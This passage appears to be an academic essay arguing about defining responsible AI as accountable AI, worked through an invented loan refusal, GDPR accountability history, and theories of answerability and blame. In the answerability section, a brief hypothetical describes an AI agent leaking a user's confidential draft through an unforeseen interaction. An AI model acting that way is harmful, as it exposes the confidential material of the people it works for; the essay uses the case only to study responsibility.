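# Responsible AI as accountable AI, and what explainability contributes to it

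## The basic terms and a worked loan refusal

Responsible AI commonly refers to efforts to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) in ways that people can defend ethically and legally. Some writing on AI governance defines the term more narrowly, with accountability as the central idea. In this sense, an organisation uses AI responsibly when it can show how it built and used a system and accepts the consequences. Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for making the workings or results of AI systems understandable to people. Many writers connect XAI with responsible AI because they expect explanations to produce trust in AI systems and make it possible to hold someone responsible for them.

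Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, trace the wish for explanations to the 1970s, when researchers built "expert systems" out of hand-written rules. The rules grew so complex that users could no longer follow them. They say interest revived around 2016 because researchers needed tools to make sense of neural networks, the EU had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and companies wanted to put AI into products where safety mattered.

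### A lender's scoring rule

A small invented case can carry most of the vocabulary. A lender gives every loan applicant a score:

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at the current address

The lender approves applicants who score 5 or more. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for two years. The score is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, so the lender refuses the loan.

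A formula like this is a model, meaning a rule that turns facts about a case into an output. The numbers 2, −3 and 1 are its parameters, or weights. A person could have picked them, but in machine learning a computer program does. The program uses records of earlier cases (here, past loans and whether the borrowers repaid) and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit those records as closely as it can get them. Suppose this lender's weights were set that way.

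Anyone can read a formula with three weights. A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent progress in AI, also has weights fitted to data, but it passes its input through many layers of multiplication with other transformations in between. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar (2025) points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, and no human can follow the path from input to output. People call such a model a black box, which is slightly misleading because its owner can usually look inside. The lender could print every step of the arithmetic, but neither the lender nor the applicant could tell from the printout why the loan was refused. Secrecy is a separate obstacle, since a lender might keep even the three-weight formula as a trade secret.

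### Explaining the refusal

A system is explainable to the extent that someone can make its workings or its results understandable to a given audience. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, included the audience in their definition because the details that make something clear depend on who is listening. For example, a table of weights may satisfy a statistician but be useless to a loan applicant. They also concede that it is hard to measure objectively whether an audience has understood.

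Authors disagree about whether interpretability, a related term, means the same thing as explainability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer as it stands, whereas explainability involves some action to clarify the model. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. A third group uses the words interchangeably.

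Beaudouin and colleagues belong to the third group because "explain" and "interpret" are synonyms in English. They add that data scientists prefer "interpretability", while policy documents more often use "explainability". In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants from industry and academia also thought the terms interchangeable. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the usual difference but says it will use both words loosely. The choice matters little for questions of accountability, so "explainability" can cover both.

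A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. The formula and the threshold of 5 are a complete global explanation of the lender's model, since they cover every possible applicant. A local explanation describes a single result. In this case, the applicant got 4 points for income, lost 3 for the missed payment and gained 2 for the address, for a total of 3, which is 2 points short of the threshold.

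The source of the explanation also matters. The lender's model is readable, which means a person can take the explanation straight from the model, and that explanation is the calculation that produced the score. Readability comes in degrees. Molnar would call only the simplest models entirely interpretable, if any. In a formula with hundreds of terms, a person can still understand each weight without grasping the whole.

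Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from the model, so an analyst has to apply another method after training, which produces a post hoc explanation. Many of these methods experiment on the model without examining its internal workings. To find out how much missed payments matter overall, the analyst can take past applicants, shuffle the missed-payment figures among them at random, run the model again and see how much its errors increase. This method, permutation feature importance, gives a global explanation.

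To explain a single refusal, the analyst might use LIME, which fits a small, readable model to the network's behaviour on inputs similar to that applicant's. The small model only approximates the network, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) warn in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that such approximations can be accurate for the case at hand but arbitrarily bad for other inputs. Molnar doubts that they are suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions, because they are themselves a kind of model on top of the one they explain.

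Some authors merge the two distinctions. Beaudouin and colleagues, for instance, treat "post hoc" as another name for "local". It is better to keep them separate because, in the lender's case, the sum 4 − 3 + 2 is local but needs no added method, and the shuffling experiment is post hoc but global.

The applicant may care less about the sum than about what would have changed the answer. A counterfactual explanation gives exactly that. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement with two parts: the system returned this score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another score if the values had been different. Their own illustration is a borrower whom a lender turns down at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest one that produces the better outcome. The invented applicant has at least two such explanations:

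- With no missed payment the score would have been 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 6, and the lender would have approved.
- With a monthly income of €3,000 it would have been 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, which is just enough.

Both statements are true and each changes a single fact, but the one about income is more useful, because the applicant might find better-paid work but cannot go back and make the missed payment on time. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may rest on correct data that the person cannot change, so they propose offering several. A third counterfactual here is that four years at the address instead of two would also give 5.

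It is unclear which of the three changes is smallest, because Wachter and colleagues do not settle how to measure the distance, and there is no obvious way to compare a thousand euros a month with two more years in the same flat. Whoever writes the refusal letter can therefore choose among true explanations, and the choice affects what the applicant does next.

Counterfactuals are attractive because they do not require a readable model. An analyst could find statements of the same form for a neural network by feeding it altered applications until the output changed. This would not require the applicant to understand the network or the lender to publish it.

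### The parties and their responsibilities

Suppose a software company developed the scoring system and sold it to the lender under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the terms for the two parties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The software company is the provider, because it developed the system and placed it on the market. The lender is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority.

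One organisation can be both, as when a lender builds a scoring system for its own use and puts it into service under its own name. A business can also be the provider without writing any of the code, if it commissioned the system and marketed it under its own name.

The applicant is the affected person, someone about whom another party makes a decision with the help of an AI system. The Act's list of definitions omits this term, but Article 86 uses it. As worded on RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* page, the article lets an affected person obtain an explanation from the deployer for certain serious decisions involving certain high-risk systems. The applicant would therefore ask the lender for an explanation, not the software company.

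The question of which of them is responsible for the refusal is ambiguous, because "responsible" has several senses and answering in one can leave the others open. The usual list of senses goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the list to AI and distinguishes four senses.

Causal responsibility is the most general kind of responsibility. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is a cause of it, even if it is not the only or most important one. The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* gives the example of weather conditions that are responsible for a humid summer, though nobody blames them for it.

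Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position. A new father, another example from *Responsibility*, has this kind of responsibility for his child before anything has happened.

Moral responsibility concerns something a person has already done. Porter and colleagues propose three conditions for it, which someone who gives away a friend's secret meets if they caused the hurt that followed, could have kept quiet, and could have foreseen the effect. The friend can then fairly ask why they gave the secret away. That person is to blame only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

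Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law can punish someone or make them pay compensation. In 2018 an Uber vehicle with an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and, as Porter and colleagues recount, she alone was held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge the Uber company that ran the programme, despite well-documented engineering failures. The case illustrates how much legal responsibility can differ from other senses of responsibility, since several parties may have contributed to the death.

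On this scheme, being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility and for liability. The scoring model has the task of scoring applicants and is a cause of the refusal, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be morally or legally responsible, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons and a system of this kind cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion for different reasons, some because such systems lack consciousness and others because they lack understanding. Whichever reason is right, anyone inquiring into blame or compensation has to look beyond the model to people and institutions.

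All four senses connect an actor with something that happened, and accountability adds a second party. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, an auditor or the applicant.

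### What the arithmetic leaves open

The applicant now has the whole rule, the sum, and three ways in which the answer would have been yes, which is a fuller explanation than most real borrowers could hope for. Under the formula, one missed payment cancels out €1,500 of monthly income, or three years at an address. Those rates follow from the weights, which came from past loans. The applicant still doesn't know which loans the software company used, or whether other records would have given other weights. The explanation also doesn't cover whether years at an address should count at all, when some people move because their work requires it, or why the lender approves at 5 and not at 3.

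Other questions concern this one application. Did the applicant really miss a payment? If the record is wrong, the correct score was 6, and the lender refused a loan that its own rule would have granted, even though the arithmetic was right for the numbers entered. Can the lender show that it ran this formula on the day, and not an earlier version with different weights? Did an employee look at the score before the letter went out, and did that employee have the authority to overrule it?

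Suppose the applicant complains. The lender blames the software company, which chose the weights, and the software company blames the lender, which supplied the payment record and set the threshold. Which of them has to answer to the applicant, who can force an answer if neither gives one, and who pays if the refusal was a mistake?

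## Responsible AI defined as accountable AI

One definition of responsible AI centers on the applicant's remaining questions about who has to answer for the refusal and who pays if it was a mistake. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025) calls an AI system responsible if it ensures auditability and accountability during its design, development and use, in keeping with its specifications and the regulations of the field it is meant for. A system is auditable when an examiner can check it and its records against stated criteria. For the loan-scoring model, those criteria would include lending rules as well as general AI law.

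The definition starts from the ordinary idea that whoever is in charge of a task assumes the consequences of their decisions, right or wrong. Under this definition, an audit before deployment checks that the system complies with the rules. After deployment, accountability determines who is liable for decisions based on the system's output, and someone has to keep monitoring its performance. If monitoring reveals a problem, the people in charge analyse the incident and reduce the risk, which may mean collecting better data or redefining the conditions in which the system may run. The redesigned system then goes through a new audit.

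The definition's subject is a system, but a scoring formula cannot assume consequences, so the definition only works if "system" includes the software company and the lender. The timing is also inconsistent, because the definition covers design and development but the paper later places accountability after deployment. In that case, nobody would have to account for the choice of training data until the model was already refusing people. The January 2026 revision, retitled *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems*, lists auditability and accountability as separate dimensions and describes accountability as both proactive and reactive, which fits the original definition better.

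### Responsible and trustworthy AI

Researchers often use "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" interchangeably, as Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) found in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues think this is a mistake. They define trustworthy AI as a paradigm that covers all the technical approaches and tools for making and using safe, legal and ethical AI systems. Its content comes from seven requirements listed by an EU expert group. People must be able to oversee a system and keep their autonomy when they use it. The system must be robust and safe, handle personal data properly, be transparent, and treat people fairly. Its designers must consider its effects on society and the environment, and someone must be accountable for it.

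*Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Díaz-Rodríguez and Del Ser, 2023) had already used the same list in moving from trustworthy AI to responsible AI systems.

In this vocabulary, "trustworthy" refers to a set of requirements and the technology for meeting them. It doesn't mean that anyone has found good reason to trust a particular system. The software company is working on trustworthy AI when it makes its model robust to unusual applications. Responsible AI emphasizes legal and ethical use, so it concerns whether the company and the lender can show a regulator what they did and who is liable for the result.

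Responsible AI and trustworthy AI overlap. Accountability is the last of the seven requirements of trustworthy AI, so a system that met all seven would already be accountable. The more useful difference is scope. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues say that an audit of a responsible system need only cover the requirements that follow from ethics, regulation, the specifications and the problem being solved. A lender could therefore pass the audit without addressing, for example, its model's environmental impact.

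Göllner and colleagues treat trust as an outcome of a responsible system, whereas Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat the methods of trustworthy AI as something developers need before they can build one.

### Lists and foundations

Many definitions of responsible AI are lists of good properties. Göllner and colleagues reviewed 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only five that explicitly set out what makes AI responsible. All five give lists that include fairness, transparency and accountability. The longest list has twelve items, including dignity and solidarity. The reviewers themselves define responsible AI as human-centred, trustworthy, ethical, explainable, privacy-preserving and secure, and they count accountability as part of ethics.

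Five out of 254 is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds. The reviewers searched for papers using terms for AI together with "privacy" and a word beginning with "ethic", "explain" or "trust", but they did not search for "responsible". The search may also be part of the reason their definition includes privacy, since it was the only value that every paper had to mention.

A list has the advantage of covering wrongs that have little to do with accountability, such as careless security. But it does not specify who must take care of each item, or what should happen when nobody does. For example, the definition by Göllner and colleagues requires decision-making to be fair, accountable and unbiased, but does not specify to whom anyone is accountable.

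Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, has a much shorter list: accountability, responsibility and transparency. In her scheme, accountability is about explaining and justifying decisions, while responsibility is about the role of the people behind the system. Defining responsible AI as accountable AI combines the two, since that definition includes assuming the consequences.

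Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, treat accountability as one of six pillars of responsible AI, alongside fairness, robustness, transparency, privacy and safety, and argue that explainability is the foundation of all six. They support this with a broad review of studies. In some, explanation methods helped people assess whether a system was fair, robust or safe. In others, explanations made a system easier to understand, which they say supports accountability in fields such as finance and law.

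This evidence shows that explanations can help, but not that everything else depends on them. For example, a regulator could compare the refusal rates of two groups of loan applicants and find a disparity worth investigating without an explanation of any individual refusal. The evidence on privacy is weaker still. Baker and Xiang report that developers can combine explanation methods with privacy-preserving techniques without giving up other requirements, so the two are compatible, but privacy does not depend on explanation.

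Joanna Bryson, another AI researcher, holds that people have enough of an explanation when they can assign accountability. The applicant's three-line sum is complete, but it falls short of this standard because it does not show whether the lender or the software company is accountable for the weights.

### Demonstrating and accepting

The accountability-based definition requires an organisation to be able to show how it built and used a system, and to accept the consequences.

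An organisation can demonstrate responsibility without accepting it. For example, a lender might keep perfect records and show them to anyone who asks, but refuse to reopen any decision and deny all liability. An organisation can also accept responsibility without demonstrating it. If a lender apologises and pays whenever a refused applicant complains but keeps no records, nobody can find out whether the same error affected people who never complained.

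The first half comes from data protection law. The first paragraph of Article 5 of the GDPR lists principles for handling personal data, such as fairness and accuracy. The second makes the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, "responsible for" complying with the first and requires it to be "able to demonstrate" compliance. The regulation's term for this duty is accountability.

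The privacy guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 1980 contained an older version of accountability, which did not require proof of compliance. They said that a data controller should be accountable for complying with measures that put the other principles into effect. Nearly thirty years later, it was still unclear how a company would demonstrate accountability or how a regulator would measure it.

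In 2009, a group of experts from government, industry and academia took up the problem in the Galway Project, hosted by Ireland's data protection commissioner. The project's paper was *Data Protection Accountability* (2009), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which belonged to the law firm Hunton & Williams. *Data Protection Accountability* proposed giving organisations more freedom to choose how they protected personal data. In return, they would take responsibility for the data and be able to demonstrate that they had the systems, policies and training to protect it. They would have to be ready to do this whenever the proper authority asked, even if nothing had gone wrong.

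The Centre noted that consumer advocates worried this approach would give people less say over how their data is used. It also left much of the detail open. A year later, in *Demonstrating and Measuring Accountability* (2010), it returned to how organisations demonstrate accountability and how regulators measure it.

The clearest forerunner of Article 5(2) is the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (2010). The Working Party, an independent body that advised on EU data protection law, thought that legal principles too often failed to change what organisations did. It drafted a duty for controllers to take appropriate and effective measures to comply with the law, and to show the supervisory authority on request that they had done so.

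The second part was meant to be enforceable on its own, so that the authority could act at once against a controller that could not produce the evidence, even if it had broken no other rule. Under such a rule, the lender's missing records would be an offence in themselves, and the applicant would not first have to prove that the refusal was wrong.

The Working Party also warned that the word "accountability" is hard to translate into most other European languages. Suggested substitutes included "reinforced responsibility", "assurance" and "trustworthiness", which mean quite different things. It therefore focused on the measures themselves. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, now describes the principle in practical terms on its *Accountability* page, as documenting data protection practices and choices.

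The second half of the definition, acceptance, is less closely tied to this history. Article 5(2) makes a controller "responsible for" compliance, which is role responsibility, a duty that exists before anything has happened, whereas accepting the consequences comes afterwards. The closest match in the Galway paper is the last of its five elements, under which organisations need a means of addressing harm to individuals and remain subject to outside enforcement.

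### The argument that accountability comes first

Someone could agree that accountability is valuable and still wonder why it should define responsible AI when fairness or safety could do so. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, argue that the other ideals depend on it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Governments and other organisations have published many ideals for AI, including transparency, interpretability and explainability, mostly in abstract terms.
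2. These ideals will have the effects people want only if they become specific and enforceable.
3. Nobody can enforce an ideal unless some party can be held to account for falling short of it.
4. Therefore the other ideals have little practical force without accountability.

Their example of the first step is the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for AI. It requires developers and users to respect people's autonomy, but it doesn't define autonomy more specifically or provide a means of enforcement.

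Their idea of accountability is close to the relationship between actor and forum that Bovens describes, with answerability at its core. Suppose the lender has promised to explain every refusal and then writes to the applicant, "Your score was too low." That is an explanation of a sort, but if nobody can demand a better one, the promise has achieved very little.

Williams and colleagues also conclude that accountability determines what the other ideals require in a given case. An instruction to be transparent is too vague until someone has decided what the information is for. An applicant who wants compensation needs evidence about one decision. If the aim is to reassure the public, information about how the lender tests its model may be more useful.

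The second premise seems too strong. Williams and colleagues accept that the other ideals have value apart from enforcement, since giving a person reasons or a hearing is a way of treating them as a person. They also quote an English judge who said in a 1994 case that giving reasons can "concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions". For example, a loan officer who writes out the reasons for a refusal may notice, even without a regulator's involvement, that the missed payment belongs to another customer. The narrower claim that unenforced ideals have little effect on an organisation that doesn't want to follow them still stands. That is probably enough for regulation, because willing organisations are not the main problem.

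The argument also applies to accountability itself. A company can list "accountability" among its values as easily as "transparency", and listing it has no more force. The argument therefore supports giving a court or regulator the power to demand answers, but it doesn't support merely ranking accountability above the other values on a list.

Even if all the premises are true, they do not establish the definition, because they show that fairness needs accountability to have force, not that an accountable organisation is fair.

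### A lender that pays and carries on

Suppose the lender gives applicants one point for each year at their address, and this rule mostly hurts seasonal workers, who move often but would have repaid their loans. The lender can reproduce every score it has issued, and it answers each complaint fully and politely. Every year the regulator finds the address rule unfair and fines the lender €200,000. The rule saves the lender €500,000 a year by preventing bad loans to other people, so the lender pays the fine, comes out €300,000 ahead and keeps refusing seasonal workers.

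This lender demonstrates everything and accepts every consequence that anyone imposes. If responsible AI means only doing those two things, the lender's scoring system is responsible AI, which is hard to believe.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues can exclude this lender because their definition requires compliance with the applicable regulation, which the lender keeps breaking. But the example still works without the fines. If no law forbids the address rule, the lender complies fully and the same workers still go without loans. They also say that a system's recommendations must be ethical as well as accountable and legally compliant. That condition would exclude the lender, but their formal definition leaves it out.

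The fine may be too low. At €600,000 the address rule would lose money, and a regulator with stronger powers could order the lender to drop it. But either response presupposes that someone has judged the rule unfair, and a procedure for calling the lender to account does not supply that judgement.

Accountability includes standards of conduct, since a person who gives an account has to be judged against something. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership required an accountable organisation to adopt policies consistent with external criteria drawn from law, generally accepted principles or industry best practice. Williams and colleagues include "by which standards?" among the questions any accountability scheme must answer. They also draw on A4Cloud, a project on accountability in data governance, which counted remedying any failure to act properly among the practices of an accountable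 organisation, something a lender that repeats the same failure every year has not done.

How far this reply works depends on what counts as a remedy. A4Cloud's description of the relevant quality allows for corrective action "and/or" a remedy for whoever was harmed. A lender could therefore meet it by compensating the seasonal workers it refused this year, and still refuse next year's. To exclude this lender, acceptance has to include an obligation to stop the refusals.

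The Working Party wrote in 2010 that a controller might adopt all the right measures, verify them, and still be doing wrong. It therefore insisted that meeting the accountability principle should create no presumption that the controller had met the other principles. Article 5 likewise sets out the principles in its first paragraph and makes the controller accountable for them in its second. A definition of responsible AI based only on the second paragraph omits what the organisation is supposed to be accountable for.

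Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "accountability", which Bovens (2010) separates in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. People who use it to name a virtue mean a good quality in an organisation or official, and they are evaluating behaviour against a set of standards. People who use it to name a mechanism mean an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. The fined lender is subject to a working mechanism but lacks the virtue. A lender in a country with no regulator might have the virtue without the mechanism, if it explained its decisions freely and corrected its mistakes because it thought it should.

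Both readings of accountability cause problems for the definition. If accountability is a virtue, the fined lender fails the test, as it should, but "responsible AI is accountable AI" then means little more than that responsible organisations behave responsibly. If accountability is a mechanism, outsiders can check whether it exists and works, but the lender passes the test when it should fail.

Reading accountability as a mechanism is more useful, as long as it isn't treated as a complete definition of responsible AI. Responsible AI must then be accountable and also meet separate standards for what AI systems may do to people. The lender's system would count as accountable, but a legislature or regulator would still have to decide whether a lender may score people by how long they have lived at one address.

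## What being accountable consists of

An accountability mechanism has several parts, and an organisation that lacks one of them can look accountable when it isn't. The basic parts are those of Bovens's relation, in which an actor answers to a forum. The actor and the forum can each be a person, a group or a company.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, start from this relation and add a reason for it. Accountability usually counterbalances an earlier delegation, in which a party called the principal gave the actor a task and the power to carry it out. For example, citizens give public servants authority to act in their interests, and then expect them to account for how they used it. The principal and the forum can be different parties, but Novelli and colleagues treat them as the same for simplicity and say their argument doesn't depend on this.

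The loan refusal doesn't fit that simplification well. The lender's shareholders, not the applicant, asked it to score people. If only principals could demand an account, the lender would owe one to its shareholders and none to the person it refused. The applicant's claim to an answer must have another basis, such as a statute or the effect of the refusal on the applicant's life.

### Why answering to oneself does not count

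Novelli and colleagues think accountability is possible only under three conditions: authority recognition, interrogation and limitation of power.

Authority recognition means that the actor accepts the forum's right to hold it to account, and that both sides accept the standards and procedures as legitimate. If the lender explains refusals only when it chooses to, even an excellent letter to the applicant is a favour. Novelli and colleagues call this "grace-and-favour reporting", a phrase they borrow from the political scientist Richard Mulgan.

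Interrogation means the actor faces scrutiny from outside. Limitation of power means the forum can monitor and evaluate what the actor does, so the actor can't use its power arbitrarily. Someone who answers only to themselves meets neither condition, because they choose the questions, decide which answers are good enough, and can drop the inquiry when it becomes unpleasant.

Such a person may still be morally responsible and feel it strongly. A loan officer who lies awake over refusing a loan is taking responsibility in that sense, but nobody else can find out what the officer concluded or object to it. Accountability can also exist without moral responsibility. Under strict liability, for instance, the law holds a company to account for harm even if it did nothing morally wrong.

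Novelli and colleagues also list internal audits and self-assessments among the processes of accountability, which seems to conflict with the rule that an actor cannot be accountable to itself. Whether it does depends on who counts as the actor. A lender's credit department is accountable to an internal auditor who can question it and report it to the board, because the auditor is a separate party. The lender as a whole is accountable only if an outsider can see the audit and reject it.

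### The seven features of the refusal

Novelli and colleagues divide the accountability relation into seven features, each of which answers a question. They call the actor the "agent", which here has nothing to do with AI agents, the programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Applied to the invented loan refusal, and assuming that the payment record was wrong, the features look like this:

| Feature | In the loan refusal | What is left without it |
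|---|---|---|
| Context (what for?) | Consumer lending, where a score decides applications | An inquiry in which nobody knows which rules apply or who may ask |
| Range (about what?) | The refusal, including the payment record, the weights and the threshold of 5 | Confirmation that 4 − 3 + 2 = 3, but no check on whether the applicant missed a payment |
| Agent (who?) | The lender for the record and the threshold, the software company for the weights | A refusal letter that names only "the system" |
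| Forum (to whom?) | The applicant, then a regulator or court | A report on lending that nobody can question |
| Standard (according to what?) | Accurate records, the lender's own rule and the law on discrimination | A full account of the refusal, but no basis for calling it wrong |
| Process (how?) | A request for an explanation, then a complaint with a deadline for the reply | A right to an answer, but no way to get one |
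| Implications (what follows?) | A corrected record, a new score of 6 and an approval | An admission that the record was wrong, and still no loan |

Context comes first because the other features depend on it. If the lender used the same score only to decide who receives an advertisement, different people might have a complaint, and different rules might apply.

Novelli and colleagues also use a loan example, in which a bank answers to a customer for its creditworthiness algorithm. They list "discriminatory data" as the standard, but that is the fault, and the standard would be the rule against discrimination. This mistake matters because people often find it easier to point to something that looks wrong than to name the rule it breaks.

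Explainability also has a fairly small place in the table. The applicant's sum and counterfactuals belong mostly to the process, as part of the lender's reply. They may also help the applicant spot something that belongs in the range, such as the missed payment. They don't create a forum or a standard, or oblige the lender to change anything.

Writers disagree about whether a relationship without consequences still counts as accountability. Novelli and colleagues quote one author, Kaler, who thinks the power to punish deserves the name, if anything, more than the duty to inform does. They also mention that ombudsmen, who monitor public officials and recommend improvements, can make separate enforcement unnecessary. For the refused applicant, the useful consequence is a second look at the application by someone with the authority to approve it, not a punishment.

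### Choosing what accountability is for

Lawmakers rarely give all seven features equal attention, because they want accountability to do different jobs. Novelli and colleagues distinguish four goals:

- Compliance binds the actor to legal, ethical or technical standards. A law with this goal would regulate how the software company chose its past loans.
- Report ensures that the actor records its conduct and can explain and justify it. Here the law would specify what the lender has to tell the applicant.
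- Oversight lets the forum gather evidence and evaluate the conduct, so the law would give a regulator power to inspect the scoring system.
- Enforcement attaches consequences, including the division of liability between the lender and the software company.

Explainable AI belongs under reporting, which is one part of accountability, alongside oversight and enforcement. Novelli and colleagues say that full disclosure is often useless when a system is opaque, so explanations selected for a particular audience have replaced it. Explanations can also inform oversight and enforcement, but only if someone has the power to act on them.

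Leaving out one of the goals weakens accountability but does not necessarily destroy it. Novelli and colleagues found that the draft AI Act put most weight on compliance and on checks made before anything goes wrong. That emphasis probably helps future loan applicants more than someone a lender has already refused, who needs an answer and a remedy.

More accountability is not always better. Novelli and colleagues describe a "many eyes" problem, in which several forums judge the same actor by different criteria. A lender could satisfy the financial regulator by keeping detailed records on every applicant, and then have to defend those records to the data protection authority. The result can be an accountability surplus, where procedures multiply and become inefficient. The opposite failure is an accountability gap, where so many people contributed to an outcome that nobody answers for it.

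### Answerable but not to blame

An actor can owe an account without having done anything wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates answerability from blameworthiness on this basis. A party is answerable if others can legitimately ask for its reasons, and blameworthy if it is a fitting target of blame or resentment. An answerable party that gives a good answer does not become blameworthy. It may offer a justification, denying that the conduct was wrong, or an excuse, conceding the wrong but giving a reason not to blame anyone for it.

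If the applicant really missed a payment and the scoring rule is lawful, the lender can justify the refusal. If the record was wrong but came from a reputable bank and nothing about it looked odd, the lender has an excuse. It could also argue that the harm fell outside its role, or apologise. The lender owes some reply in every case, and blame is appropriate only if that reply fails.

Baum and colleagues, using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, say that the applicant holds a power, because asking for reasons obliges the lender to respond. This power comes from the interests that the lender's role requires it to protect, and it does not depend on whether the lender can give a good technical answer. A lender that switched to a neural network would still be obliged to respond, even though nobody can read the network.

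How far answerability extends when everyone behaved well is disputed. The philosopher David Shoemaker ties it to a person's judgement. On his account, as Baum and colleagues present it, people are answerable for a harm only if it makes sense for them to look back and revise how they make decisions. They must also have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which nobody has when the harm was unforeseeable.

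Suppose a researcher gives an AI agent careful instructions for handling her correspondence, and the agent leaks a confidential draft through an interaction nobody could have predicted. She has no faulty policy to revise, so on Shoemaker's account she has nothing to answer for.

Maximilian Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The researcher had no chance to stop this leak as it happened, but she did have an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is itself a response to the reasons against leaking. She is therefore answerable even though she did everything right. Kiener calls this strict answerability, by analogy with criminal offences that require no intention or negligence.

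The reply seems right for harms that a role already covers. A researcher can guard against leaks, but "anything an AI agent might do" is so broad that the precautions would never end, and someone has to define the role before it is clear which harms it covers. Part of the dispute may also be about the word "responsible". Shoemaker could agree that the researcher owes her colleagues an account of what happened, and deny only that this makes her responsible for it. Accountability requires that account, but it doesn't require settling whether she is responsible.

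### A judge who never blames the wrong party

Computer security researchers define accountability more strictly, in terms of blame. *Accountability* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) is about protocols for tasks such as electronic voting, auctions and contract signing, where the parties may have reasons to cheat. Each party has steps to follow, which together should achieve a goal, such as a correct count of the votes. A judge, which can be a person or a program, examines the evidence afterwards and names the parties that misbehaved.

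For any run *r* of the protocol, let *D(r)* be the set of parties that departed from their steps and *B(r)* the set of parties that the judge blames. In simplified form, the judge has to meet two conditions:

- *B(r)* ⊆ *D(r)* in every run. The judge never blames a party that followed the protocol.
- If the goal fails in *r*, then *B(r)* ≠ ∅. The judge blames at least one party.

Either condition is trivial to meet on its own, because a judge could meet the first by blaming no one and the second by blaming everyone.

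*Automated Analysis of Accountability* explains that verifiability, a weaker property than accountability, requires only that someone can detect the failure of a goal. An applicant who proves that the payment record was wrong has detected a failure, but still doesn't know whether the lender sent the wrong figure or the software company's program misread the correct one. Küsters and colleagues prove that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability.

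Under the two conditions, the judge must blame someone if the goal fails, and that party must have broken the protocol. So the goal can fail only when somebody breaks the protocol. If the applicant can suffer a wrongful refusal even when every party does its job correctly, no judge can meet both conditions.

The evidence also has to differ according to who was at fault. Suppose only the lender erred in one run and only the software company erred in another, but both runs left identical records. The judge must then reach the same verdict in both. Blaming the lender would be unfair in the second run, and blaming the company would be unfair in the first, so the judge can blame neither, which breaks the second condition. The judge could truthfully say that one of the two was at fault, but that would not help an applicant decide whom to sue.

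AI supply chains make this harder because they often have more than two parties. *LAAF*, a review of accountability for large language models (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four groups. Providers supply the underlying model, integrators build software around it, deployers use that software in an organisation, and overseers check on it. To satisfy the security definition, each group would need explicit steps to follow, the steps would have to be sufficient for the goal, and the evidence would have to show who departed from them. Providers also update models after release, so the judge needs to know which version was running at the time.

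The requirement for explicit steps is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose the contract says that the software company must train its model on "suitable" data, and the company used loans from a period when few borrowers moved house. If experts disagree about whether the data was suitable, the judge can't tell whether the company broke the protocol, and risks blaming a company that followed it or excusing one that didn't. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem inside organisations. Vague terms leave them unsure what the law requires, so they can't set up adequate accountability mechanisms.

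Courts don't meet the security definition either. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) describes accountability in cryptography as a way to obtain undeniable proof of misbehaviour, but courts accept some risk of a wrong verdict. The definition is still useful as an ideal, and it fits well with strict answerability. A forum can demand an answer from every party in the chain and reserve blame for those that broke a rule.

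### The Medicare portal breach

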